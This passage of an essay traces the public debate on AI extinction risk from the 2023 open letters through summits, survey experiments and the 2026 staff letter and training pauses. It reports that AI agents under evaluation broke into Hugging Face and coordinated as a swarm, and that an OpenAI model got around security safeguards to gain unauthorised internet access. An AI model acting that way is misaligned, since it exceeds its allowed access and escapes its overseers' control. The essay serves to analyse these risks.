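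The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on May 30. In one sentence, it says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that it wanted to make this easier. The statement is easy to sign because it does not specify how AI might cause extinction. It therefore shows that many experts took the danger seriously but does not support any particular account of it.

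The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, and two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he should learn not to sign group statements. He was worried about AI combined with robotics, because such systems affect the physical world directly and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw defeats every system of the same kind. His concern is much closer to the worry about shared software in power grids than to the fear of a superintelligent agent.

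Baum writes that LLMs were arguably the first actual AI systems to raise significant concern about takeover. The "arguably" is important because the pause letter's signatories were worried about what would come after GPT-4, and did not ask OpenAI to withdraw it. They could still define the danger by comparison with GPT-4, a product already on sale, which nobody could have done with a hypothetical system like the paperclip maximiser.

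Governments quickly began to speak more seriously about AI risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reports that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months before the statement. By the time the statement appeared, the US government's research plan called for work on existential risk. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that his government was looking at the matter very carefully.

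### The objection that extinction is a distraction

Many people who worked on AI's existing harms thought this attention was misplaced. In *AI Risks* (2023), Schneier and Nathan Sanders divide the debate into "doomsayers", who fear extinction, "reformers", who want to fix present harms, and "warriors", who talk about national security and competition with China. They agree with the reformers that there is already plenty to worry about, including biased policing, software that ranks women's job applications lower, and contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. They warn that talk of the apocalypse could distract from these problems and from the power of the companies involved.

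Baum writes that Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, made the same objection with her colleagues in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* describes an editorial in which the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Britain's House of Lords later said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds a concern about poorer countries, arguing that when wealthy groups treat extinction as the most important risk, they attract investment to the digital economy while ignoring the people it already harms.

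A reader of Schneier and Sanders's essay replied that extinction had seemed a distant risk only because powerful AI had seemed far off. If such AI might arrive within ten years, people alive today have reason to worry for their own sake. Some critics also suspected that companies encouraged the fear to make their products look more advanced. Baum finds this plausible but notes that corporations have usually played down the dangers of what they sell, to protect their reputations and avoid regulation.

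The two kinds of harm may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does can make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-written falsehoods made people distrust health officials, a country might respond more slowly to a deadly new disease. Reducing the present harm would then also reduce the existential risk. Not every present harm has this effect, but an unfair hiring program deserves fixing even if it doesn't affect humanity's survival.

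### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 from the United States.

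One group of participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw five about AI's immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

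The table shows how the extinction headlines affected these ratings. The numbers in brackets are p-values, adjusted for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (0.00) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
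| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. If the headlines had also distracted them from immediate harms, the other three rows would show negative numbers, but only one result is negative. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale.

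That result narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, so it would be wrong to ignore it. But the adjustment is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none were true, about three would still pass an unadjusted test by chance. The third experiment was larger and found a slight change in the opposite direction. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms from AI were more likely than existential ones.

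The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people forget about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and they do not test the more worrying form of the objection, which is that the two kinds of harm compete for policymakers' time and funders' money. That competition can exist even if participants rate both kinds of harm as serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

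### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to Baum, one document prepared for the summit treated LLMs as possible forerunners of AI that could take over. The governments present, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. Safety remained a focus at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024.

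At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, policymakers shifted their focus away from existential risk, as Brookings notes. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The Brookings article welcomes the change, arguing that more urgent harms should come first. It argues that progress in LLMs had slowed, and cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also says there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. OpenAI's figures for its own research agents show that this is no longer true.

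The Paris summit also complicates the distraction objection, because it shows that less attention to one kind of risk does not guarantee more attention to another. Governments moved extinction from the centre of their agenda only 15 months after Bletchley, but Vance replaced it with economic growth rather than bias or working conditions.

The public campaign continued without governments. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. In the institute's own polling, 64% of respondents agreed and 5% favoured the status quo.

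### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this debate starts from the wrong picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject the idea of AI as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. They compare it to electricity, whose effects were transformative but slow. Factories gained little from electric power for decades, until their owners rearranged them around production lines.

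They expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which isn't known when a prediction would be useful. Failures like this give hospitals and companies that run power grids a reason to be cautious.

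Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In this scenario, an AI pursues the wrong goal with disastrous results. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero, and that research could show whether it is. For example, astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was on course either to hit or to miss, and further measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because whether war happens depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

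They doubt such a catastrophe mainly because people test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then switch it off and redesign it, long before anyone gave it control of anything important. They also regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help detect it.

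Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect experts to agree about these risks, so they recommend resilience, meaning preparation that limits damage whatever happens. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better computer security would help whether or not superintelligence is possible. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power.

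They admit that this last recommendation involves a trade-off. Releasing models openly lets more people use them for defence, but nobody could recall the copies if a model turned out to be uncontrollable.

The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for the argument about minor tasks. The agents had no important job and were only taking a test, when bad behaviour should be harmless, but they still broke into another company. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that risks come mainly from the use of AI rather than its development, but this harm happened during development. In their favour, Hugging Face locked the agents out within days and investigators studied what had gone wrong, which is how they expect people to make a normal technology safer.

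### Old theories and new agents

Some people think the debate never adjusted to LLMs. A participant in the LessWrong discussion complains that people still talk about agents all the time, "but LLMs aren't agents". This participant thinks the field set its agenda more than ten years earlier and now forces the technology to fit that agenda. Another replies that the leading companies are deliberately making LLMs more agentic, because AI that can work on its own is worth more than a chatbot.

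The first participant answers that such systems would still differ from those in the old thought experiments, because optimising for a goal is not the basic thing they do. People might hold on to the old theories so firmly that they end up building what the theories describe. The second asks whether "LLMs do not optimize for a goal" will still be a valid objection in 2030, and the first expects that it will.

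The events of 2026 support the reply about what companies would build, but the complaint is partly right about what the resulting systems would be like. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were hundreds of copies that wrote to one another and sometimes made sacrifices for the group, unlike the single mind with a fixed utility function in the old thought experiments.

### Loss of control returns

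The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, distinguished lasting loss of control from misuse and malfunctions. According to the German article *Anthropic bremst*, the report found that AI systems had begun to show some of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but not enough to cause one. After July, people could discuss loss of control as something that had already happened in a limited sense.

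Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He had been a leading advocate of fast AI development, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he then spoke of slowing it to give society time to prepare. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a similar change in its writer, who already worked for an AI safety organisation. The writer had found extinction arguments convincing for years without really believing them, and had scoffed at the idea that an AI might break out during an evaluation.

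In September, a United Nations scientific panel presented its first report on AI risks. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* says that the panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This definition is much easier to meet than Baum's, which requires that AI controls the world and people can never switch it off. The July attack arguably met the panel's definition for a few days, but it was very far from meeting Baum's. Two people who both say that AI companies have lost control may therefore mean very different things.

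The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Reports could have increased even if each agent behaved no worse, because more people were using agents and more were looking for misbehaviour.

### The staff letter and the pauses

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives. The signatories mainly worried that AI would automate AI research, and that new abilities might then appear faster than people could understand or control them.

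The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing progress. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes their explanation that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause. In this respect they asked for less than the 2023 letter did, but this time the signatories were building the systems.

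The companies did pause some of their own work. Altman said the July attack had forced OpenAI to stop training. OpenAI stopped again in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company halted training and evaluation for most of its capable models and said this had hurt it competitively.

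On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

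Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the state of the art and using it in research on making later models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days, and its researchers could still use the previous model during them.

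Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and new safeguards before it crosses each threshold. They argue that even an obedient AI could become hard to control if people no longer understood its decisions. Enforcing such limits would require a reliable way to measure abilities beyond the human level. METR's difficulty in measuring long tasks suggests that those abilities would be hard to measure.

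The delay drew criticism from people who wanted much more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants an immediate pause, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

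*Same Song, New Ticker*, by a very different critic, doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic had begun selling shares to the public eleven days earlier, and its products had continued to appear on time. But the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The filing is reasonable evidence that the delay was real, but not that it made anyone safer.

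Amodei's proposals for new laws would partly address this criticism. They include compulsory outside testing and independent evaluators working inside each company, so outsiders would no longer have to rely on a company's own account of what it had done. Finland and Norway had called in September for mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail.

The debate is now also about whether humans should keep control, not just how. According to Lotz, Axios reported in November that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei disputed the report and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

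### Attention to infrastructure

It is hard to tell whether AI in power grids and other infrastructure has gained or lost attention. Neither 2023 letter mentions power grids, and the 2026 staff letter is about automated research. But infrastructure appears in arguments about losing control of AI, including Baum's scenario of gradual takeover.

After the July attack, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote to the leading companies, warning that society's essential systems are at risk if researchers cannot stop models from going rogue (New York State Assembly, 2026). US banks have reportedly restricted what their agents can access. India's central bank has proposed that financial companies be able to override or switch off their models.

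In these examples, an agent might attack or misuse infrastructure. The ordinary failures that worry grid engineers, such as bad forecasts, have much less to do with the public argument about extinction. People who once presented infrastructure as a more serious concern than LLMs now have to consider LLMs as one of the dangers to it.

The evidence for this history is mainly testimony and public documents. Krueger recalls how the field looked to someone who had wanted it to change, and open letters show what their signatories were willing to endorse. Hoes and Gilardi measured public opinion over a few months in 2024, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience counts incidents. To measure how attention moved, researchers would have to count papers, grants and regulators' working hours by subject over the whole period. That count could also show whether concern about extinction took resources from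 work on present harms, which the survey experiments could not show.
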